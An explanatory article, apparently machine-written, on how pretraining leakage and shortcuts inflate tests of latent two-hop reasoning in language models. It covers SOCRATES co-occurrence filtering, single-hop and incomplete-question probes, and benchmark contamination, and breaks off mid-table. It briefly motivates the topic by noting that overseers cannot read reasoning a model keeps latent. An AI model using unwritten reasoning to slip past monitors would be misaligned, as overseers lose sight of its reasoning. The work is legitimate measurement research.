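# Pretraining leakage in tests of reasoning over a language model's own knowledge, and filtering by knowledge probing

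## What these tests measure and how pretraining can spoil them

A large language model learns facts by predicting text, mostly during pretraining, the long first stage in which it is trained on a large share of the public web. If a model completes "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" with "Lula" without being given a document containing the name, the answer must come from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Facts a model can produce this way are usually called parametric knowledge. The example is from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* by Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024).

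Some tests measure whether a model can combine two such facts. For example, answering "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" takes two facts: Johansson was born in 1984, and the United States hosted the 1984 Games. Researchers call this a two-hop question. It names Johansson, the head entity (e1), but not 1984, the bridge entity (e2), which the model has to supply. The answer entity (e3) is the United States. Yang and colleagues write the two facts as the triplets (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3). If the relations are read as functions, the answer is r2(r1(e1)), where r1 maps a person to their year of birth and r2 maps a year to the country that hosted that year's Summer Games.

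A model can reach the answer by first writing out its steps, called a chain of thought (Johansson was born in 1984, the 1984 Games were in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States). It can also answer at once, in which case any combining of facts happens inside the network, which researchers call latent reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrates the contrast with a question about who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. One reply gives only the name Camilo José Cela; the other first states that Swift was born in 1989. Recent work also uses "latent" to describe models whose intermediate steps are continuous internal states instead of words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) examines such models. The tests discussed here mostly use ordinary models instructed to answer immediately.

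If a model combines facts, correcting one of them should also change the conclusions that follow from it, but a model that stored each conclusion separately would need more than its base facts edited, as Yang and colleagues point out. The other reason to measure latent reasoning is oversight. People and other models can inspect a chain of thought directly, as *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes, but they cannot read reasoning that the model doesn't write out. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) use two-hop questions to find out how much of this unwritten reasoning a model can do.

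An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model retrieved a right answer or reasoned its way to it. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by how much the model transforms what it has stored. Retrieval recalls a fact more or less as it stands, while reasoning derives something by composing, calculating or comparing. Evans thinks models have probably not memorised the Taylor Swift question, but says of telling reasoning from memory in general, "Often we do not know for sure."

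### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues gave the field its starting measure in 2022. They put two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts to OpenAI's GPT-3 family of models. As Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, describe the result, the models consistently failed questions whose two halves they could answer. The compositionality gap is the size of that failure:

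compositionality gap = (questions with both parts right but the whole wrong) ÷ (questions with both parts right)

A model that never learned Johansson's birth year will probably miss the Olympics question, but that miss is not evidence about its ability to combine facts, so the measure leaves the question out of the denominator. *Composition Collapse* (2026) uses the term somewhat loosely, describing the gap as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy. That is a different number because it also includes questions where the model lacked one of the facts.

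Size alone did not close the gap. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports that Press and colleagues found it persisted up to 175 billion parameters. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it again on newer models, using four tasks (one goes from a book to its author's year of birth) with 100 examples each. In Meta's Llama 3 family, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement from 70 to 405 billion parameters. OpenAI's o4-mini, which is trained to reason in writing, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. But o4-mini was allowed up to 2,000 tokens to reason in, so its score does not measure latent reasoning. *Composition Collapse* also found that written reasoning helps. Once the test had confirmed that the model knew the parts, allowing a chain of thought recovered 70 to 75%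 of the remaining failures, so the model mostly had the facts but failed to combine them in one go.

More recent models also do better when they answer without writing out intermediate steps. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, required immediate answers to questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions right, so the gap in GPT-3 doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of this kind of network.

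All of these figures assume that a model reaches its correct answers by combining facts it knows. A model that knows both facts behind the Johansson question but guesses "the United States" narrows its gap as much as one that reasons through 1984. Latent composability, a later measure associated with the SOCRATES dataset, is meant to address this problem. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without written steps, counting only questions whose component facts it knows and that pass checks for shortcuts.

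### Three ways for an answer to leak

From here on, pretraining leakage means anything a model learns in pretraining that lets it answer a test item without the reasoning the item is meant to test. Much of it consists of shortcuts, which are learned associations that let the model answer from only part of the question. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes shortcuts as correlations and surface heuristics that mimic reasoning without the underlying computation. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) sets out three hypotheses about how training text might lead a model to produce a correct-looking fact. These hypotheses concern single facts, but each has a two-hop counterpart.

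The simplest possibility is that the model stored the whole answer as one fact. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, give the example "Which continent will host the next Olympic Games", with Japan as the host. Someone reasoning it out would go from the Games to Japan and from Japan to Asia. A model may instead have learned "the next Olympic Games" and "Asia" as a pair, without using Japan at all. Both routes give the same answer as long as the facts don't change. If someone edits the model so that the host is France, it should switch to Europe if it goes through the country, but it will keep answering Asia if it stored the pair. For the Johansson question, one page of trivia about celebrities born in Olympic years would be enough for a model to learn the answer this way.

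A model can also get the answer right without having seen it written down, if the head entity and the answer entity often appear together in its training text. Ju and colleagues counted such pairs in Wikipedia. For "What is the country of citizenship of Twitter's CEO?", Twitter and the United States of America co-occur 35,435 times. For a question about the headquarters of the company that makes Fanta, Fanta and Atlanta co-occur 25,834 times. A model could get both right without knowing who runs Twitter or who makes Fanta. Jerry Rivers and Donald Trump never co-occur in the same text, so a model can't rely on co-occurrence to name the head of state of Rivers's country.

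Elazar and colleagues illustrate the same habit with "Barack Obama was born in". A model might ignore the word "born" and name the place that appears most often near Obama, which in their example is Chicago, a wrong answer. The habit would give the right answer for Johansson, because she is American and her name must often appear near "United States". There is evidence that co-occurrence matters for ordinary recall too. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that, for films and songs, the co-occurrence of question and answer entities tracked accuracy better than the popularity of either one. The pattern did not hold for basketball players and their birthplaces, where co-occurrences were sparse.

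The last route needs no head entity, because the wording of the relation makes one answer a good guess. The United States has hosted the Summer Olympics four times, more than any other country, so it is a good guess for someone who hears only "which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year". *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) raises the same concern about "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". With the song deleted, leaving "The spouse of the performer is", a model may still produce Yoko Ono because she is a famous spouse of a famous performer.

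Guessing of this kind is sometimes sensible. Elazar and colleagues mention the physicist Enrico Fermi. A model that never learned where he was born might reasonably infer Rome from his Italian name, and it would be right. But in a test of composition the correct guess is noise, because the test counts it as combining facts when the model did not combine any.

Elazar and colleagues estimated the causal effect of each of their three hypotheses on 32 pretrained models and found significant effects. Their models were of an older type that fills in a blanked-out word, and each prompt concerned a single fact, so the result carries over to two-hop questions only by analogy. Still, it makes it hard to assume by default that a right answer did not come through one of these routes.

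### Leaked facts and leaked test items

Most discussion of contaminated benchmarks concerns a different problem, in which the benchmark's own text appears in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test in which base models, which have only been pretrained, answer a benchmark question and then keep writing. Some reproduced other questions from the same benchmark word for word, with the answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, along with the reference solutions; DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When leaked items earned no credit, the Baidu model fell from first to last among the four models compared.

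None of the three routes above requires a leaked copy of the test. If someone wrote the Johansson question this morning and showed it to nobody, a model would have no copy to recite, and a search of the training data for the test's text would find nothing. But "the United States" would still be a good guess, and the training data would still contain the fact that Johansson is American. Keeping a test secret keeps its items out of the training data, but not the facts and word statistics that the items rest on.

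The two problems can overlap, because a model may store a whole answer after training on a published question with its answer attached. In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao asked on Manifold, a prediction market, whether by 2026 models could give the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which Euler died, without a chain of thought. Greenblatt reports that two models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got it right 128 times out of 128. By then the question had been public for about three years, so the 60% on Greenblatt's newly built dataset is better evidence of composition than the perfect score on Gao's question.

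The standard remedy for leaked items is to collect new questions, but *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a new question may still draw on old knowledge. The benchmark instead uses facts that changed after a model's training data ends, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, and supplies a Wikipedia article stating the new fact. This is a much stronger guard than a recent publication date, but it can still fail for two-hop questions. One example asks who coaches the team Messi plays for. The answer is Gerardo Martino, who had coached Messi at Barcelona and with Argentina about a decade earlier. Text from long before the move mentions the two men together, so a model could answer correctly without knowing anything about Inter Miami.

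### Three probes

Researchers often cannot search the pretraining data for every route to every answer, because many developers do not publish that data, and Balesni and colleagues describe filtering documents at this scale as notoriously difficult. Researchers therefore question the model itself, which is called knowledge probing. (The term also covers reading a model's internal states to find out which facts it holds.) Three such probes recur: the single-hop check, the incomplete-question check and the closed-book filter. Biran and colleagues use the first two on their two-hop prompts. The closed-book filter is for tests that give the model material to work with, as AntiLeakBench does with its articles.

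A question can pass both the single-hop and incomplete-question checks even if the model stored the whole answer as one fact. The model may well know both parts separately and fail on the shortened question, but recall the answer when it sees the full wording.

| Probe | What it asks the model | Explanation it is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop check | Each component fact separately: "When was Scarlett Johansson born?" and "Which country hosted the 1984 Summer Olympics?" | The model missed the two-hop question because it lacked a fact, or got it right without having both facts to combine |
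| Incomplete-question check | The question with a piece missing, such as the head entity: "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year this person was born?" | The model guessed from the wording of the relation, or from an association between head and answer |
| Closed-book filter | The full question, before the model gets the documents, tools or new facts that the test supplies | The model could already answer from parametric knowledge and had no need of the supplied material |

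## Counting how often question and answer appear together in training text

The single-hop and incomplete-question checks can both miss an answer that a model stored whole, so researchers also search the training text. If the head entity and the answer entity never appear in the same document, the model can't have learned the whole answer from one document or linked the two names just because they appeared together.

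Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a test on this principle in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* and named it SOCRATES, from "shortcut-free latent reasoning". The final version of the paper appeared in 2025 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference. Sohee Yang also led the separate study behind the Stevie Wonder example.

### Building SOCRATES

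Yang and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores them as triplets, and joined triplets that share a bridge entity. For example, they joined a person's year of birth to the winner of that year's Nobel Prize in Literature, and a university's country to that country's national anthem. They wanted pairs of facts that are well known separately but that people rarely have reason to write down together. Such pairs occur when the bridge has many possible values, many head entities share each value, and the answer isn't easy to guess. A question about someone's blood type would fail the last condition. They avoided facts that change, such as a company's chief executive, because models trained at different times would have learned different answers. They also avoided relations that often have several right answers, such as a person's children.

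They then removed pairs in which the head and the answer have some other obvious connection. The Johansson question fails this filter because the host of the 1984 Games is also her home country. For questions about an event in someone's birth year, they therefore required the host country to differ from the person's country of birth and citizenship. For questions about a Nobel laureate in the year of a university's founding, they excluded laureates who came from the university's country or held a degree from the university.

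A model can sometimes guess the bridge without knowing anything about the entity, as with the University of Washington's country. The researchers therefore asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the item if either model was right. Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, passed this filter, as did the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea.

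These rules left about 100,000 questions. Yang and colleagues then searched six public training corpora, with roughly 4.8 billion unique documents in total, as a proxy for the models' own training data. About nine tenths of the documents come from Dolma v1.5, which the Allen Institute for AI used to train its open model OLMo. For each question, the researchers searched for every combination of the names that Wikidata lists for the head entity and the answer entity, ignoring capitalization, and removed the question if even one document matched. They also required the two entities in each single fact to appear together at least once in Dolma v1.5, so that a model had some chance of learning those facts.

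About 32,000 questions remained. Questions with a year as the bridge now outnumbered the others so heavily that the researchers kept only a sample of them, which reduced the total to 7,232.

### One average, two very different scores

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had the highest latent composability scores, at 8.4% and 7.6%. Scores varied greatly with the kind of bridge.

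| Bridge | Questions | Example | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 6,975 | Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year this person was born? | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Country | 166 | What is the national anthem of the country where this university is? | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| University | 58 | Who founded the university where this person was an undergraduate? | too few questions | too few questions |
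| City | 33 | In which year did this person's birth city host the Eurovision Song Contest? | too few questions | too few questions |

Year questions make up 96% of SOCRATES and country questions about 2%, so the overall average of about 8% is close to the year score. With equal numbers of the two, the same results would have averaged about 45%. Yang and colleagues make the same point and recommend reporting each type separately. The overall average mostly reflects which questions passed the co-occurrence filter, and it's a poor summary of how well these models combine facts in general.

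The score of over 80% for countries is based on only 166 questions and largely reflects performance on national anthems. Of those questions, 123 ask for a country's anthem, 36 ask for the numeric code that an international standard assigns to the country, and 7 ask when it was founded.

In one example that the researchers kept out of the released set, Qwen 2 72B could correctly state that Nyenrode Business University was founded in 1946 and that Hermann Hesse won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year. When asked who won the prize in the year the university was founded, however, it named Albert Camus. But in another example kept out of the set, it correctly gave "Nokor Reach" when asked for the anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based, which is Cambodia.

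Most of the difficulty disappeared when models used a chain of thought. GPT-4o reached 92.8%, and scores no longer depended much on the type of bridge. Models almost never answered a question correctly without a chain of thought but incorrectly with one. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed with a chain of thought, it had written down the wrong bridge entity 96% of the time. Telling it to think step by step "only internally", with a hint to work out the bridge first, did not improve its score, which was 6.1%. Without a chain of thought, larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones. On questions that both models in a pair could be scored on, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4.

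All of these models are from 2024. Current models would likely do much better on the year questions, judging by Gemini 3 Pro's results on Greenblatt's questions, some of which also have a number, such as an age, as the intermediate answer. However, Greenblatt did not apply the SOCRATES filters to his questions.

### What the filters change

Yang and colleagues also audited Compositional Celebrities, an older test that Press and colleagues built to study the compositionality gap. It contains 8,693 questions in 17 categories. For 7,415 of them, or 85.3%, at least one document in Dolma v1.5 contained both the head entity and the answer. The search found no such document for the other 1,278 (misprinted as 1,728 in the paper's table). It used one corpus and did not try every alias, so a fuller search would have found more co-occurrences.

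Match rates differ a lot between categories, and some of the differences have more to do with the counting method than with leakage. All the questions asking for the capital of a celebrity's birth country had a match, which is a real concern because an article about a French actor will often mention Paris. All the questions asking for the country's latitude, rounded to a whole number, also had a match, but a long page about a celebrity is likely to contain almost any small number somewhere, in a date or an age, and no model will learn the latitude of France that way. Only 21% of the questions asking for the country's name in Urdu had a match, presumably because pages that name the celebrity in English rarely contain Urdu. Co-occurrence therefore cannot rule out a shortcut for 85.3% of questions, but the share that models actually answered by shortcut could be much smaller.

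To measure how much the filters affect scores, the researchers built a second dataset with almost the same mix of question types as SOCRATES but without the filters. Latent composability was about three times as high on average on the unfiltered dataset, and higher for every model they compared.

This is good evidence that a careless test overstates how well models reason, but the factor of three can't be attributed to co-occurrence alone. The unprotected version also dropped the rules about other connections between head and answer, and its scoring kept questions that a model could guess and answers in which a model had written out the bridge entity first. Head entities that share documents with the answer also tend to be more famous, and models may know facts about famous entities more firmly. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports a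 related pattern in OLMo, where the more often the entities in a relation appeared together in training, the better a simple linear rule captured that relation inside the model, with a correlation of 0.82. Some of the extra right answers on the unprotected set could therefore come from real composition over well-learned facts. An experiment that switched the filters on one at a time and matched the entities for fame would separate these explanations.

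### A model whose training order is public

For most models, outsiders have to rely on a proxy corpus. OLMo 7B is an exception, because its developers released the training text, the order in which it was used, and 557 snapshots of the model from during training. Yang and colleagues indexed every training sequence (a stretch of text that the model processes at once) and kept only questions whose head and answer never appeared in the same sequence. They also dropped any question that the model could have guessed at any snapshot. That left 110 questions whose two parts OLMo answered correctly at some point in training. It answered 13 of the combined questions (about 12%) correctly at some point, 12 of them only after it had learned both single facts.

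One would expect that order if the model was combining the facts, but it isn't conclusive, because models tend to learn simple facts before complicated ones anyway. Success "at some point" is also a generous standard, because a model that switches between plausible answers has 557 chances to give the right one. In the thirteenth case, OLMo gave the right answer before it had learned both parts, so it can't have combined them, even though the question had passed every filter.

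Yang and colleagues consider the numbers too small for quantitative analysis, but the result does support the claim that a small model can sometimes answer a two-hop question without having seen the head entity and the answer in the same stretch of text.

### When a shared document proves little

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did much of the early work on this kind of counting. They ran entity-recognition software over several large training corpora and counted the documents that contained both the subject and the answer of a trivia question, such as Dante and Florence. They then read one matching document for each of 300 questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% were no help. The 300 questions were mostly ordinary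 trivia, where a document that names both entities often has a reason to state the connection. The share of useful documents is probably much lower for two-hop questions.

Language models often fail to learn a fact even when their training documents state it. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten training documents contained both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer, and more than 55% when about ten thousand did. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that OLMo 2 models missed between 17 and 30% of multiple-choice questions written from their own training text. To test whether the number of matching documents affects accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues deleted those documents for a sample of questions and retrained a model. Accuracy fell significantly on questions that had many matching documents before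 the deletion, but changed little on those that had few.

SOCRATES removes a question if even one of 4.8 billion documents matches it. On this evidence, a single match seldom gives a model the answer, so many of the roughly 68,000 questions it discarded were probably sound. A looser threshold, say ten documents, would have kept more of them and might have left a better balance between countries and years, but it would have given a weaker guarantee against leakage.

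Some matches are false. In one of the sample items that Yang and colleagues print, the answer is the golfer Jack Nicklaus, whose names in Wikidata include "Bear". If the search ignores capitalization, a document that mentions the head entity and contains the word "bear" would count as a match. The listed names for the United States include "US", which would also match the pronoun "us".

Frequent co-occurrence can teach a model to produce a name without teaching it a usable fact. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) further trained Llama 3 and Gemma models on made-up statements such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", each in ten phrasings. Afterwards the models answered direct questions perfectly, but they scored only 35 to 39% on two-hop questions. They also rated "Copperton" about as likely after "The capital city of Andoria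 is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". Zhang and colleagues then taught the same facts through indirect clues, in passages that mentioned other cities as often as the right one, and two-hop scores rose to between 81 and 93%. A co-occurrence filter should catch answers that rest only on this kind of word pairing, and one aimed at frequent pairs would catch most of them.

The filter is more likely to discard questions about famous people and places, because these appear in more documents and so have more chances of an accidental match. The remaining questions lean towards obscure head entities, which models may know well enough to pass a single-hop check but not well enough to use in further reasoning. The low year scores may therefore understate what the same models could do with familiar names.

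### When a count of zero is wrong

Kandpal and colleagues threw out every question with a count of zero, because they thought a zero most likely meant that their software had misidentified an entity. Every question in SOCRATES has a count of zero. A true zero is more plausible there, since perhaps nobody has ever discussed who won the Nobel Prize in the year Nyenrode Business University opened, whereas somebody has almost certainly written down the answer to a trivia question. Still, the decision by Kandpal and colleagues is a reason to ask how a zero could be mistaken.

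Searching for an entity's name misses passages that refer to it in other ways. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) measured this on a training corpus made from English Wikipedia. It used software to label entities in the text, including indirect mentions such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and compared searching by label with several kinds of string search. Searching by label found more correct passages for 66 to 80% of the 1,000 entities tested, depending on the string search. Adding aliases to the string search did not help. The version that used aliases and ignored capitals is close to the method behind SOCRATES, and its precision fell as low as 27% as it returned more passages. Missed mentions matter less for SOCRATES than for a search for passages, because SOCRATES counts whole documents and a document that refers to "the team" usually names the team somewhere.

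A corpus can pass the usual string checks and still contain most of a benchmark in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1% sample of the open Olmo 3 pretraining text, and all of the later training data, for reworded versions of test problems. They found them for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for at least 76% of the problems they took from the competition site CodeForces. No single standard string-based method removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. A programming task is much easier to reword than the name of a Nobel laureate, so string searches should miss a far smaller share of two-hop facts.

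Translation is a more likely source of missed matches for SOCRATES. Yang and colleagues collected their facts in English, and the only name they listed for the Cambodian anthem was "Nokor Reach" in Latin letters. A Khmer page about the university that spelled the anthem in Khmer script would not match. The country questions are especially likely to be affected, because the researchers deliberately kept places whose country is hard to guess from an English name, and other languages may well cover many of those places better than English does.

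A model may also have trained on text outside the proxy corpus. Kandpal and colleagues provide some reassurance. They compared five corpora and found that the counts ranked trivia questions in much the same order, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so a question that is rare in one public corpus is usually rare in another. But they left out zero counts, so their comparison is little help in judging whether a pair missing from one corpus is missing from the rest. It also doesn't cover private data, or artificial text that a developer generated from a database like Wikidata, which could state two-hop facts directly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude such text, but they consider it very unlikely because a model trained on it would not score so low without a chain of thought. This argument is good for the year questions but poor for the country questions, where the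 models scored very high.

Finally, the head and answer can be linked through several documents even if none of them contains both. Suppose some pages mention the Royal University of Law and Economics together with Phnom Penh, and others mention Phnom Penh together with "Nokor Reach". A model might loosely associate the university with "Nokor Reach" through Phnom Penh, without working out which country the university is in. Whether that counts as reasoning is debatable, but it isn't the composition that the question is meant to test, and counting documents that contain both the head and the answer can't detect it.

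Undetected leakage can't have added more than about 6 points to the year score, because that score is only about 6%. It could have inflated the country score much more, and Yang and colleagues ran an extra check on those questions. They used Google Search, which they estimate covers about 400 billion documents, to remove country questions whose head and answer appeared together anywhere in its results. Only five models still had at least 30 usable questions, but their scores fell by an average of only 3% in relative terms, equivalent to a drop from 80% to about 78%. This is the strongest evidence that the country result is real, although a search engine is not a complete index. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) note in *OLMoTrace* that commercial search engines may drop results for efficiency or profitability.

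Yang and colleagues guess that questions about countries are so much easier because facts about countries often appear in combination in pretraining text, which gives models practice at combining them. An experiment by Karmim and colleagues makes this result harder to explain. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, some of whom also appeared in text that combined two facts. After further training on two-hop questions, the models correctly answered up to 76% of such questions about people from the combined text, but never more than about 2% for people who had appeared only in single-fact biographies. In these models, practice at combining facts about some people did not carry over to others. If large models worked the same way, they should have failed the country questions, since the head entities supposedly never appeared with the answers. Either large models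 can do something that these small ones can't, or some of the zero counts are wrong. The first explanation is quite plausible, since the small models had at most 774 million parameters and their training text used only two kinds of relation between people.

### Searching complete training corpora

Since 2024, better search tools have removed some of the need for a proxy, at least for open models. OLMoTrace searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words) used to train OLMo 2 32B Instruct, including those from stages after pretraining. It finds exact matches for a typical model response in about 4.5 seconds. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search engine over 45.6 terabytes of text and reports substantial overlap between that text and 12 of 24 widely used benchmarks. Both tools match exact strings, so they solve the coverage problem but miss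 reworded or translated text. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a matching document as the cause of a model's output.

Entity labels like those Gottesman and colleagues produced handle names better. With these labels, they found that the number of passages containing both the subject and the answer predicted a model's accuracy better than the popularity of either entity did. That supports counting pairs, as SOCRATES does, over just choosing obscure entities.

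Researchers can also track these counts over the course of training. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted how often each entity, under all of its names, had appeared in OLMo 2's training text up to each saved snapshot. They asked the models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to pick the entity that had appeared more often, in this case France. Later they tended to pick by position in the question, and only after that did they start to pick the correct answer. The phases came in this order in models of up to 32 billion parameters, although not every phase appeared for every task and size. In small models trained from scratch, using text that mentioned the entities about equally often weakened the first phase, so the difference in frequency was a cause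 of the habit. The bias towards frequent names never went away completely in those small models.

These were comparisons between two named entities, but the method would also work for two-hop questions. SOCRATES uses one total count for the whole corpus. Running counts would let researchers compare a model's answer at each snapshot with the text it had been trained on by then, for thousands of questions instead of the 110 in the OLMo 7B analysis.

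It is hard to find a model that knows enough facts and whose training text can be searched. The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on their labelled Wikipedia have up to one billion parameters. They answered at most 7.4% of the questions in PopQA, a test of single facts about entities of varying fame, so they would know both facts needed for very few two-hop questions. The highest country scores in SOCRATES come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, but nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI can search their training text.

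## Asking for the parts and for incomplete questions

Yang and colleagues gave SOCRATES a second filter that needs only the model's own answers, not its training text. Their corpus search removed questions for all models at once, but this filter runs separately for each model because models differ in what they know and what they can guess.

Here is how it would treat the Johansson question, with wording made up for the example:

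1. Ask for each fact separately. If the model gets either one wrong, leave the question out of its score.
2. Ask the two-hop question and instruct the model to answer at once.
3. Ask it without the head entity, with "this person" in place of Johansson's name.
4. Ask it without the first relation, which links the head entity to the bridge: "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year of Scarlett Johansson?"
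5. If the answer in step 2 was right, check whether the model also answered "the United States" in step 3 or 4, or wrote "1984" on the way to its answer. In either case, leave the question out of its score.

Models don't always follow the instruction in step 2. Balesni and colleagues tell their models to answer "directly, without any other text before or after your answer", but a model may still reply "1984, so the United States". Writing the year first is a very short chain of thought, and nobody can tell whether the model would have reached the answer without it, so Yang and colleagues discard the question instead of marking it right or wrong.

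### Checking the parts

The small models that Karmim and colleagues trained on invented people show why the single-hop check in step 1 matters. On people who had appeared only in single-fact biographies, accuracy was 97% in the baseline runs and 83% in another, yet the models failed questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" Missing facts could explain some of those failures, so Karmim and colleagues recalculated the success rate using only questions where the model had answered both parts correctly. The rate stayed very low in most set-ups, which means missing facts can't be the main explanation.

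How often a model knows the parts is also a poor guide to how often it will combine them. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 18 kinds of two-step task, some factual and some involving arithmetic or word puzzles. Across the tasks, they found no correlation (an r² of 0.00) between the share of examples where the model got every part right and the share where it also got the whole right. The compositionality gap ranged from 20% to 100%, depending on the task.

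Some questions can be split into parts in more than one way. A model could give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus" by finding the opposite and then translating it, or by translating "bogus" and then finding the opposite. When both routes were valid, Khandelwal and Pavlick required the model to know the steps of both. Most factual two-hop questions have one obvious route, and the single-hop check covers only that one. A model that fails the check could in principle still reach the answer by combining other facts.

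A model that passes the check has the facts it needs, but it may not use them. Khandelwal and Pavlick found cases where a model knew both parts and answered correctly, but they could detect no trace of the intermediate fact in its internal states. The incomplete-question check is meant to catch some of these cases without examining those states.

### What each missing phrase exposes

Biran and colleagues use the query "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", whose answer is "Yoko Ono". Leaving out the head entity, Imagine, shows whether a model is guessing from the wording alone, as it is when it completes "The spouse of the performer is" with "Yoko Ono". Leaving out the first relation shows whether the model links the head entity directly to the answer. The query then becomes "The spouse of Imagine is". A song has no spouse, so a model that still answers "Yoko Ono" has probably linked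 her name to the song's title.

An item from Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks shows why one shortened version of a question isn't enough. It links the Toyota Alphard, a minivan, to its maker, and then to the city where the maker has its headquarters, also called Toyota. Suppose the question is "In which city is the headquarters of the maker of the Toyota Alphard?" If the car's name is removed, a model has almost nothing to go on and will probably fail, so the question looks sound. If only "the maker of" is removed, the model can answer correctly by repeating "Toyota" from the question.

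For a Norwegian born in 1984, the version without the name is more useful, because her name has no special link to the United States and only the wording of the question gives the answer away. Neither procedure leaves out the second relation. There would be little point in doing so, because "The performer of Imagine is" is a complete query whose correct answer is John Lennon.

Leaving out the first relation has a drawback, because a model may be able to fill it in. For example, "the national anthem of the University of Washington" only makes sense as the anthem of the university's country. A model that reads it that way and answers correctly has combined two facts, but the filter counts the answer as a guess and removes the question. A model can't do this when the head entity is missing, because it has nothing specific to reason from. A correct answer without the head entity is therefore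 better evidence of a shortcut than a correct answer without the relation.

In *REALHOP*, Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to tests that supply documents. They leave the question intact and delete the evidence for one step at a time, counting only questions that the model answered correctly with all the evidence present. They tested three recent models on three standard collections of multi-hop questions, MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. On average, a deletion prevented the right answer only 27.4% of the time on MuSiQue, 16.6% on HotpotQA and 17.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The models usually answered correctly without evidence that the question was supposed to require, whether because they remembered the answer, found another path through the documents or picked up on a cue.

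Tao and colleagues also deleted irrelevant text of similar length, and accuracy hardly changed, so the failures came from losing the evidence and not from deletion itself. Biran and colleagues have no equivalent control. A model might complete "The spouse of Imagine is" wrongly because the sentence is odd, even if the model associates Yoko Ono with the song. The test would then count the query as one that the model can't guess.

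### Two versions of the check

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 queries from Wikidata, choosing bridge entities with many statements there. They gave both shortened versions of every query to each of six open models and dropped the query for any model that completed either version correctly. This left each model with its own subset, ranging from 70,334 queries for Llama 3 70B to 74,056 for Pythia 12B. The models therefore completed at least one shortened version correctly for between 10 and 14% of the queries.

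The percentages are shares of all queries, including the many that a model can't answer in any form. If a model answers only a small share of the full queries correctly, guessable queries equal to 10% of the whole set could account for most of its right answers. Biran and colleagues don't report how many of the correctly answered queries were guessable.

Biran and colleagues wanted cases of success and failure to compare inside the models, not to produce a score. A success is a query where the model answers the whole query correctly and gets the first fact right. A failure is one where it gets both facts right but the whole query wrong. They don't test the second fact for successes, so a model that had stored "Yoko Ono" as the answer to the whole query, without knowing whom Lennon married, would be counted as succeeding. This is unlikely for such a famous couple but plausible for other queries.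 In the SOCRATES study, OLMo answered one two-hop question correctly before it had learned both parts. Biran and colleagues then sampled at most 100 successes and 50 failures for each type of bridge entity, which gave 388 successes and 351 failures for Llama 2 7B. Because of these caps, the counts don't measure how often the model succeeds.

| | Biran and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
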